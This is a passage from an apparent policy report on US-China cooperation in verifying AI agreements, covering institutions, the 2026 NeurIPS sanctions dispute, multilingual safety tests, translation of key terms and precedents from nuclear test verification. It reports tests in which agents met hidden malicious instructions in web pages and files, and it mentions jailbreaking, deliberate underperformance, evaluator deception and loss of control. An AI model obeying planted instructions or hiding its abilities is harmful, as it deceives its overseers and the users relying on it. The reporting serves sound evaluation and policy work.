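Tsinghua exerts its influence largely by advising the government. Xue Lan, who leads its governance institute, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The foreign ministry depends on such institutes because it has little technical capacity. Another possible partner is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the scientist Zeng Yi has led since it was founded in February 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a more awkward partner because the United States added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025.

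The Chinese work that Asia Society describes consists mostly of evaluations and risk frameworks. Verifying an agreement through attestation and recomputation would also require people who know the internal workings of Chinese chips, and many of them work for companies under American restrictions, such as Huawei.

Several ministries would have to cooperate as well. The last column here is an estimate of what a verification agreement would require from each.

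| Body | Its claim on AI | What an agreement would probably need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online content, algorithms and data security | A list of models in public use |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Standards for chips and monitoring devices |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment and data centres | A list of large data centres |
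| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding | Money and approval for joint research |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks | Negotiators |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, cybercrime and network security | Consent to what foreign inspectors may see |
| People's Liberation Army | Military use | Declarations about military models |

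The foreign ministry would probably represent China in any talks, but it can't give orders to the other institutions involved. An American team could reach a sound technical agreement with Chinese diplomats and scientists, then find that none of them had the authority to open a data centre for inspection.

### Does Beijing lack an evaluator with authority?

Asia Society concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". If so, China has no obvious body to run joint tests with Washington or receive the results.

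China's internet regulator in practice decides whether a large language model service can open to the public, because developers have to undergo security assessments and file their services with it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no such power. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, under the regulator's guidance, issued a framework that grades AI risks and covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. If the regulator added tests for these dangers to its filing process and gave the work to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China could fairly quickly have an evaluator backed by regulatory power.

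It doesn't appear to have done so. The regulator is mainly concerned with information control and data security, and filing applies to services offered to the public. It would not assess a model that a company or the army used only internally, though an agreement like the one in the example rule would have to cover such a model. The Chinese institutes that can assess advanced models have no authority to demand them, and they don't appear to work as closely with developers as CAISI does or to have a way of testing under classified conditions.

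This evidence comes from public sources, so it may miss secret testers in China's security services or army. Such testers could warn China's leaders about a dangerous model, but they would be of little use for designing a test that Americans also had to trust.

The claim therefore holds if an empowered evaluator means one public body with both the skill and the authority. By that standard the United States doesn't have one either, although it is closer because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Asia Society expects that talks with Washington could push China to concentrate its testing in fewer institutes with more authority.

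### How often researchers from the two countries write together

Chinese and American researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the foreign country where American researchers most often had co-authors. It stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data.

In this count, a paper adds one to the score of each foreign country where an author's institution is based. Suppose American researchers publish 100 papers: 80 with no foreign co-author, 10 with Chinese co-authors, 5 with British co-authors and 5 with both. China scores 15 and Britain 10, a total of 25, although only 20 papers had foreign co-authors. The ranking of partners is still informative, but adding the scores would exaggerate foreign cooperation. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The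 count is based on institution, not nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American.

Newer figures cover AI as a whole and show collaboration declining. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years, told The Wire China that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. She sees two clusters forming, one centred on each country. China could remain America's largest partner in safety research while the joint share of all AI papers falls, so the two findings don't conflict. Neither shows whether joint safety research has declined since 2022.

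Researchers describe a growing reluctance to work together. Ren Mengye of New York University said he saw very few collaborations, if any, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. American academics may have to check whether a partner has military links or appears on sanctions lists. Another American professor, who works only on public research, told The Wire China that he was very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues because it might attract scrutiny. Researchers this wary of working together on ordinary papers are unlikely to volunteer for a project on inspecting military computers.

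### Why a shared method needs public attacks

A state can't accept a verification tool merely because the other state's experts reported no flaws in it. They may have missed one, or found one and kept quiet.

Cryptographers have already faced the suspicion that a tool's designer may have built in a back door. In 2006 NIST approved Dual EC, a method for producing random numbers that used constants from the US National Security Agency. At a conference in 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose those constants could have kept a secret key for predicting the method's output. NIST withdrew Dual EC in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion. The Chinese government would have the same worry about an American tool, and would have more reason to accept it if Chinese researchers had spent several years attacking it in public.

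Academic conferences provide some of what this requires. Under its handbook, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026), one of the largest in AI, hides authors' names from reviewers, encourages authors to submit their code, and has a category for negative results, where a paper on a broken verification method might fit. But reviewers have little time and would rarely build a device and try to defeat it. Most serious attacks come after publication, from people who want to publish them.

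Most papers on verifying AI agreements have appeared online as reports or working papers, so Chinese engineers can read them without going through a conference. But finding a way to defeat a verification method proposed in one of these papers could take months, and academics need to show their employers something for that time. Usually this is a paper at a respected conference, so the conference has to accept their work and their employer has to recognise the conference.

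### The NeurIPS dispute

By 2026 Chinese institutions had become central to the leading AI conferences. KrASIA reported that NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, accepted 5,290 of them and drew about 25,000 attendees. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) counted the institutions behind all the accepted papers for the website AI World. By their count, Tsinghua came first, Google second and Peking University third, and China overtook the United States in the number of papers.

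A similar count followed the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. According to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the output of the top 50 institutions and Hong Kong for 7.7 per cent. These percentages exclude institutions outside the top 50, so they don't establish the claim by some social media users that China produced more than half of all the papers.

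On 23 March 2026 the American foundation that runs NeurIPS published its 2026 handbook, which for the first time explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several lists and includes dozens of Chinese organisations, such as Huawei and the AI company SenseTime.

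The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by asking researchers not to submit papers or do academic work for the conference. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles. Some people outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers that year.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, condemned NeurIPS for "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange". The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* reported that the association would stop taking funding applications from scholars who wanted to attend, and would not recognise papers the conference accepted in 2026. The Chinese Association of Automation also urged its members not to submit.

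The organisers apologised the same day, four days after publishing the handbook, and replaced the link. They blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. They said the rule covered only the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may do almost no business. Huawei and SenseTime appear in the wider search tool because of a much narrower restriction, which stops Americans from investing in them. Caixin placed both companies on the Specially Designated Nationals list, but the correction would not have helped them if they were on it.

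The China Association for Science and Technology kept its penalty after the apology. The Wire China also reported that the association and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how the conferences could become more competitive.

### The precedents of 2004 and 2019

In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under American embargoes. This allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large American publisher and professional body, to continue reviewing papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba. But according to Caixin, co-authoring a paper with a sanctioned party, or substantially rewriting it, might still count as a prohibited service. If so, American law could restrict helping to build a Chinese tool more than criticising it.

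In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, and IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors, though they could still submit papers. After Chinese academics protested, IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the law required and lifted the restriction within days.

Both organisations had read American law more strictly than it required, and both reversed course in less than a week. The NeurIPS rule would have gone further by barring people from publishing as well as reviewing. The later dispute also did more lasting damage, since a Chinese national body continued to penalise researchers for taking part after the organisers had backed down. If a treaty depended on joint research, negotiators could reduce this risk by asking both governments for written permission to review, publish and co-author work on verification, including work by people at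 listed companies.

### Submissions and attendance afterwards

Researchers had to decide by May whether to submit to NeurIPS. One Chinese scientist who had been an area chair for the conference, a senior role overseeing paper reviews, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared for their careers. It is hard to tell how many stayed away without a breakdown of the 2026 submissions by country.

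The indirect signs don't suggest a collapse. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and accepted 102, but these figures cover all countries. The organisers also invited Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to speak at the main venue in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) calls Liu the conference's first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China. Liu spent more than 20 years at Microsoft's research laboratories, which have long been one of the main links between the two countries' AI communities.

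None of the four papers that won the main awards at NeurIPS 2026 came from a mainland Chinese institution, according to 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026). A runner-up was a joint paper by researchers in Shenzhen and at the University of Southern California. So few awards can't show how many Chinese researchers submitted papers, but some were still willing to write with Americans and submit to NeurIPS.

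Before the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence met in Germany in August 2026, the China Computer Federation lowered it from the top grade to the second in a ranking that Chinese universities use in promotions. Chinese researchers still sent more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The article concludes that people may overestimate the ranking's influence. That may be true, but a second-grade paper still earns some credit, whereas the China Association for Science and Technology would give none for a NeurIPS paper.

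Attendance was a bigger problem there than submissions. The conference registered 669 people from China, more than from any other country, but far fewer seemed to be in the hall. An Bo, one of the programme's organisers, said the German consulate in Guangzhou had rejected many visa applications. This matters a good deal for joint work on verification, because people must be in the same room as a sealed box or a network tap to inspect it.

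NeurIPS met in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta in 2026, which gave researchers two ways to attend without an American visa. The NeurIPS foundation must still follow American law wherever it holds the conference. Yasser Roudi, of King's College London, told The Transmitter that moving such conferences out of the United States would be fine if it made them more inclusive, and other researchers suggested moving the foundation itself. The rule on which institutions are eligible has become less clear. By November the handbook's section on it was a single line referring readers to US State Department guidelines.

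### Closed models and open technical reports

The two countries' companies also differ in how much they publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number of parameters, the design, the number of training tokens and the hours of chip time. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, but not its training data.

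Open weights make it easier for both sides to try out verification methods on Chinese models. A researcher in California can audit a DeepSeek model or rerun the company's work, and a researcher in Beijing can repeat every step. When Anthropic reports what its tools found inside Claude, neither researcher can check the result on the same model. Anthropic can publish the method and a version for an open model, but outsiders have to assume that what worked on the open model would also work on Claude.

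The division has exceptions. In 2026, the American company Nvidia won a NeurIPS award for a paper that fully described how it had trained a reasoning model, including the recipe for the training data. The model had learned partly from a DeepSeek model, which it then outperformed on several coding tests. American companies also publish a lot of safety research, some of it unflattering to their own products. A Chinese company may describe in detail how it built a model but say little about whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

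Chinese researchers have argued that they need access to American models to assess their safety properly. Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. The two sides could avoid this dispute during development by building verification tools on open models from both countries, though they would still have to test the finished tools on closed models.

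Once a tool is in use, publishing an attack on it shows a cheating state how to get past it. Software companies handle this problem by reporting a flaw to the software's maker first and publishing it after it is fixed. A treaty could require anyone working on its tools to report flaws to both governments at the same time, with a fixed delay before publication. Current practice is far from that. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their cryptographic findings of December 2026 to Washington and restricted other access to them.

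## Language: translated tests, terms and documents

A flaw report sent to both governments must mean the same thing in Chinese and English. So must the tests a model has to pass and the rule that requires them.

### The same model in two languages

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in Chinese. Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) have measured such differences in two joint exercises that included Mandarin. UK AISI lists ten members of the network, including the United States but not China. All the members except the United States took part in both exercises: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Neither report names the United States as a participant, so the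 exercises included neither party to a US-China agreement.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of the two exercises, which took place in early 2025 according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). Another model graded the answers, and then people who knew the language graded them again. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

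On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages, including Mandarin, were slightly worse than in English, but none fell more than about 10 to 15 per cent behind. The models were weakest on jailbreaking prompts, where only 65 and 67 per cent of their Mandarin answers were acceptable. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. More than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and another language arose because the model gave a different answer, not because the graders judged the same answer differently.

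The second exercise tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that each language had 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. Some users asked for something harmful. Others made an innocent request, but a web page or file that the agent opened contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third kind of task was innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. Australia's team wrote the Mandarin chapter, which gives these pass rates:

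| Task | Model A, English | Model A, Chinese | Model B, English | Model B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 56% | 38% | 44% | 28% |
| Harmful request, leak | 34% | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| Hidden instruction, fraud | 31% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Hidden instruction, leak | 84% | 56% | 4% | 20% |
| Innocent but risky request, leak | 72% | 68% | 12% | 48% |

Model A, the larger of the two, was safer in English on every kind of task. Model B often did better in Chinese on the leak tasks, partly because its tools kept failing in English and tasks disrupted this way didn't count as passes. The samples are tiny. The fraud figures for hidden instructions, 31 and 8 per cent, are consistent with four passes and one pass out of 13 tasks.

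Faulty translation caused some of the differences. In one task that called for Chinese names, the agents planned in Chinese but passed English values to their tools, and completed only part of the work. Translators also sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that had to look it up. Such errors make it harder to catch a model that underperforms on purpose, because a gap in performance between the Chinese and English versions of a task may be due only to a mistranslated file name.

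Newer results suggest that the language gap depends heavily on the model. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of how models answer children, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a safety score of 3.85 in English and 3.28 in Mandarin. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.92 in English and 3.99 in Mandarin. The gap may well be smaller in larger models, although these two also come from different releases.

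All these studies mainly measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on. A state that holds the weights can train refusals away, so the results are more relevant to rules about public services than to a cap on dangerous abilities. To check a cap, testers should try both languages and use the higher score, since a model that can write an exploit when asked in Chinese has that ability even if it doesn't write one when asked in English.

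### Graders that disagree

Large or sealed tests may have to rely on an automatic grader, which may be less reliable in Chinese. In the first exercise, the automatic grades differed from human grades on 10.6 per cent of Mandarin answers and 18.9 per cent of Japanese ones, compared with 5 per cent or less in English. The grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

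Agreement on 89.4 per cent of answers sounds better than it is, because two graders who accept most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the model and the people each accepted 80 per cent of the Mandarin answers, they would agree by chance on 68 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²). *κ* would then be about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) found an average *κ* of 0.63 between a grading model and people across South Asian languages.

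Grading agents was harder. The better of the two grading models disagreed with people on 12 per cent of fraud tasks and 20 per cent of leak tasks in English, and on 34 and 52 per cent in Chinese. The Chinese figures average about 43 per cent, but Seah and colleagues give 36 per cent as this grader's highest overall rate in any language. The difference may arise because the overall rates leave out tasks that people couldn't classify, while the Mandarin chapter's figures seem to include them.

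In Mandarin, both grading models were also stricter than human graders, although they were more lenient in most other languages. Under a treaty, a strict grader would report violations that a Chinese reader would not recognise. Human evaluators also disagreed with each other in the first exercise when a model repeated a password from its prompt, apparently by accident. The Chinese evaluator counted the attack as a success, but the English evaluator did not.

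China would probably want more control over such a test than some participants had in the first exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Singapore ran the tests and built the grading tools. If the United States and China each graded a shared sample in both languages before the real test, they could at least find out how often their grades differed.

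### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for general harm and "security" when they have an attacker in mind, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains, so a translator from Chinese has to choose between them. DigiChina used "security" in *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019). The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has "safety" in the title and "security" in its first principle. Some writers use both words, as in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*.

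The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It covers a wide range of *anquan* risks. Models may invent facts, produce illegal content, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or attack computer systems without instructions. AI may escape human control, and chips may contain back doors. The framework also lists the risk of countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. The English edition calls all of these "safety risks", so on the framework's terms American chip policy is a threat to AI safety.

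Western documents about advanced AI tend to have shorter lists of risks. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model document that the American evaluation group based mainly on a draft EU code, names four unacceptable risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Chinese framework also covers at least cyber attacks and loss of control, and its first section calls for work on common principles for catastrophic risks.

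However, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a Chinese interview that the framework isn't mandatory, though regulators can measure companies against it. China's more detailed standards focus much more on content. One, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists more than 30 risks. Some of these, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar abroad, but the standard also covers how companies should handle questions about China's political system and history. The newsletter AI Safety in China found that the final versions of the first national standards cover only current harms, but an earlier issue noted that plans for future standards mention the risks of advanced AI.

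Western tests also cover content, including insults, pornography and cheating at school, so the dispute is over which content counts. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a benchmark built from government and company rules, has a category, "Disrupting Social Order", that it marks as unique to China. On a scale where 1 means refusing every request, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.83 in this category, higher than Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.77) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.61). The prompts were in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and the Chinese models might have refused more often in Chinese.

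China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Some Chinese scholars are similarly suspicious of the American term. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that "AI security" should not become an excuse for restricting open models and scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai added that China would not accept a risk assessment framework defined by the United States alone.

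### A rule that reads two ways

Suppose the two governments sign this sentence: "Before a large model is put into use, an independent body must verify that it is safe."

An American official might take "safe" to mean that the model can't help much with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. A Chinese official could take *anquan* to include the content rules that Chinese companies already follow. A Chinese model could then receive a certificate for giving approved answers about history, even though nobody had tested its hacking ability, and an American model that was useless to hackers could fail because it discussed Chinese politics freely.

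"Verify" is just as hard to translate. Arms controllers writing in Chinese usually use *hecha* (核查), which suggests inspections. Engineers use *yanzheng* (验证) for checking that something works as specified, which is similar to how Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* uses "verification" in English. Chinese AI policy often uses *heyan* (核验), which is closer to confirming a claim. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an expert describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties carry out *heyan*, and regulators recheck some of the results. All of this could happen without foreign inspectors visiting the site. If the Chinese text of the treaty used *heyan*, Beijing could argue that a Chinese laboratory's certificate was enough.

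The earlier example rule partly avoids the problem because it refers to "an agreed set of evaluations" and doesn't mention safety. The parties would still need an annex, in both languages, listing the tests, the pass marks and who could run them. Drafting it would expose the disagreement before anyone signed.

### Who translates Chinese documents

Many Chinese technical papers on AI safety appear in English because their authors want international readers. Policy is harder to follow from abroad. The China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly digest from the Safe AI Forum, describes Chinese sources as scattered across agencies and almost too numerous for any one organisation to follow. It warns that, as a result, discussions of international coordination often rely on an outdated picture of China.

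A few small groups do much of the translation. CSET concentrates on standards, and Concordia AI's newsletter summarises the views of Chinese experts. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* provides the official notice for version 2.0 of the framework in English, with the bilingual text attached. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) is an English translation of a Party newspaper article, published on a personal blog. Some documents are also translated into Chinese, including METR's model framework.

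The most important Chinese documents often have official English versions, but the remarks explaining them may not. In CNR's Chinese article on version 3.0 of the framework, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. An American planning joint tests would want to know this but could easily miss it by reading only the framework.

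### What machine translation has changed

By 2026 anyone who finds Wang's remarks can have a chatbot translate them in seconds. The software behind *AIR-BENCH Live* automatically searches the Chinese regulator's website, picks out relevant rules and translates them into English, and people review the results. Language is now a minor obstacle for published texts, and finding the relevant pages is harder. Translation can't help with documents that aren't public, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot* reports that China's standards body has become less transparent and often delays publication.

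A fluent translation can still be imprecise about a term. CADE's summary, *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, reads well, but it calls the document a "Security" framework where the official English title has "Safety". The text was probably pasted from a chatbot, since the words "ChatGPT said:" appear above it. The discrepancy matters little to a casual reader, but it might lose a treaty lawyer an argument about what the document covers.

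Translating tests takes more care than translating documents. Seah and colleagues found that machine translation handled tools written in code poorly and still needed human review. The models in both exercises are now old, and better ones should make fewer such mistakes. But even a correctly translated request may not be the same offence under another country's law. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese answers in the first exercise, found that a request to copy T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" did not test for copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

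Better software won't settle whether a model that criticises the Communist Party has failed a safety test. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed talks on terminology and risk frameworks as one of several narrow topics on which China and the United States could cooperate. They could start by listing failures that both already recognise, such as helping with a cyber attack or deceiving an evaluator, and write a test for each in both languages. Political content could stay under each country's own law, as long as neither side insisted on including it in the shared criteria for passing.

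## Which technical work rivals can safely share

To write a shared hacking test, American and Chinese experts would have to tell each other which attacks worry them and how they get a model to perform at its best. Other joint work gives away much less. Bucknall and colleagues compare areas of safety research by asking four questions about each:

1. Could the work make AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways?
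2. Could it help the rival more than it helps its partner?
3. Could it expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as a country's cyber defences?
4. Could it give a partner the chance to sabotage or misuse something?

Safety and capability are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, which reduces some risks, but also more useful to everyone, including armed forces. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper with Western and Chinese authors, points out that some safety measures may even require advanced AI to work. A country that shared such measures would be sharing capabilities too.

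### Four areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues put their questions to verification methods, protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and software) and evaluations. In brief, their answers are:

| Area | Makes AI more capable? | Helps the rival more? | Exposes secrets? | Allows sabotage or misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Rarely | Rarely | Possibly, about chips and data-centre security | Yes, through a hidden flaw |
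| Protocols | No, if they record existing knowledge | Very little | Avoidable | Not directly, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, because it has many uses | Possibly, but this is hard to hide on a shared system | Sometimes, about national infrastructure | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, if they share elicitation methods | Yes, for weapons and hacking | Yes, if testers get special access |

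Verification does well on the first two questions because it mostly confirms existing claims. A method for proving how much computation a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. The parties can also agree in advance on what a tool may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first. Hardware tools are riskier because designing them may require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips.

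Protocols can cover subjects that look sensitive. For instance, two states could agree on the protection that model weights need while each keeps its own security measures secret. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments often use standards to favour their own companies.

The main problem with sharing evaluations is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A technique that draws out a model's hacking ability in a test would work just as well in an attack. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure progress.

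Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against working on the harder two. Some differences within an area are larger than those between areas. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) applied similar criteria to unofficial US-China discussions. They thought it fairly safe to share technical details of tests for abilities that might help a model escape human oversight. Such tests don't require knowledge of weapons.

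*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests that the United States and China exchange the best methods for red-teaming models, or attacking them to find weaknesses, in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. Judged by the four questions, these methods are among the hardest to share because they combine elicitation methods with knowledge of weapons.

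Guest and Williams also warn that a country may reveal how capable its own AI is, a risk that the four questions largely do not cover. If American experts proposed a test far too hard for any public model, their Chinese colleagues might guess that an unreleased American model could pass it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Bucknall and colleagues and adopts their idea of "areas of mutual interest", in which it includes risk thresholds and hardware for verifying agreements. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they weren't committing their employers or governments to anything.

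### Applying the questions to interpretability

Bucknall and colleagues don't assess interpretability, and nobody else appears to have applied their four questions to it. Doing so gives a mixed result.

Interpretability research can make AI more capable. Guest and Williams note that some of it seems to have helped developers increase how much text a model can take in at once. Their examples of safety research with few such side effects don't include interpretability. The Singapore Consensus doesn't mark it as an area of mutual interest either, although it says it hasn't marked every example.

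Joint work might help China more than the United States, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done much of the leading research. But they have already published a good deal of it. Working on open-weight models poses little risk to secrets, but the internals of a closed model could reveal details of its design.

Sabotage could be very hard to notice. A state that supplied the labelled examples for a probe could leave out the kind of deception its own models use. The probe would then pass every test on the shared examples but miss that deception. Each state would need to test the probe on examples that the other had never seen.

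By these answers, joint interpretability research on open models is about as easy to share as verification work, but a joint audit of a closed model would be at least as hard to share as an evaluation.

### The seismic experiments of 1986 and 1988

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses this precedent to argue that states should want to share ways of keeping AI under control, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. But the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. They also didn't make the weapons more powerful, whereas many methods for controlling AI make it more useful.

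A closer precedent for joint verification work began with a private group. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States hadn't ratified it, and the Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main test site. By July, American scientists were recording ground movements at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 km from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Five more stations followed, two in Kazakhstan and three around the Nevada test site.

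The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests, so the scientists measured background noise and earthquakes, and later chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes. They found that the local rock carried high-frequency waves well, so nearby instruments could detect very small explosions. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1987, it insisted that the Americans switch off their instruments during each test. The stations in Kazakhstan therefore never recorded a Soviet nuclear test, but the project showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its territory.

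The properties of the rock were also central to the dispute over cheating. Seismologists estimate the yield *Y* of an explosion, in kilotons, from its magnitude *m*:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the ground. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under Kazakhstan, so the same explosion produces a lower magnitude in Nevada. If an analyst used the Nevada value of *a* for a Soviet test, and it was 0.35 too low, the estimated yield would be too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 440.

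In 1988 the two governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Besides seismometers, they used a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the one containing the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed more of the cable, and the scientists used electrical pulses to measure how quickly the intact part shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so they could calculate the yield from the wave's speed, to within about 30 per cent. They could use the result to correct the seismic formula for that site.

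In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. The protocol also let the testing state fit devices that blocked any cable signal unrelated to the yield, in case the cables picked up secret information about the bomb's design.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still isn't in force, but its monitoring network is operating. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which cites the 1988 experiment as a precedent for developing AI verification with rivals, reports that the network has more than 330 facilities. The 1986 and 1988 experiments only partly explain either treaty. By 1990 the Cold War was ending and both governments wanted agreements, and the experiments gave them a method they had already tried together.

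### Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The United States and China tried something similar in the mid-1990s. Scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met colleagues from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They kept to subjects such as test-ban verification, export controls and the protection of nuclear material from theft. In July 1998, at an institute in Beijing, they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

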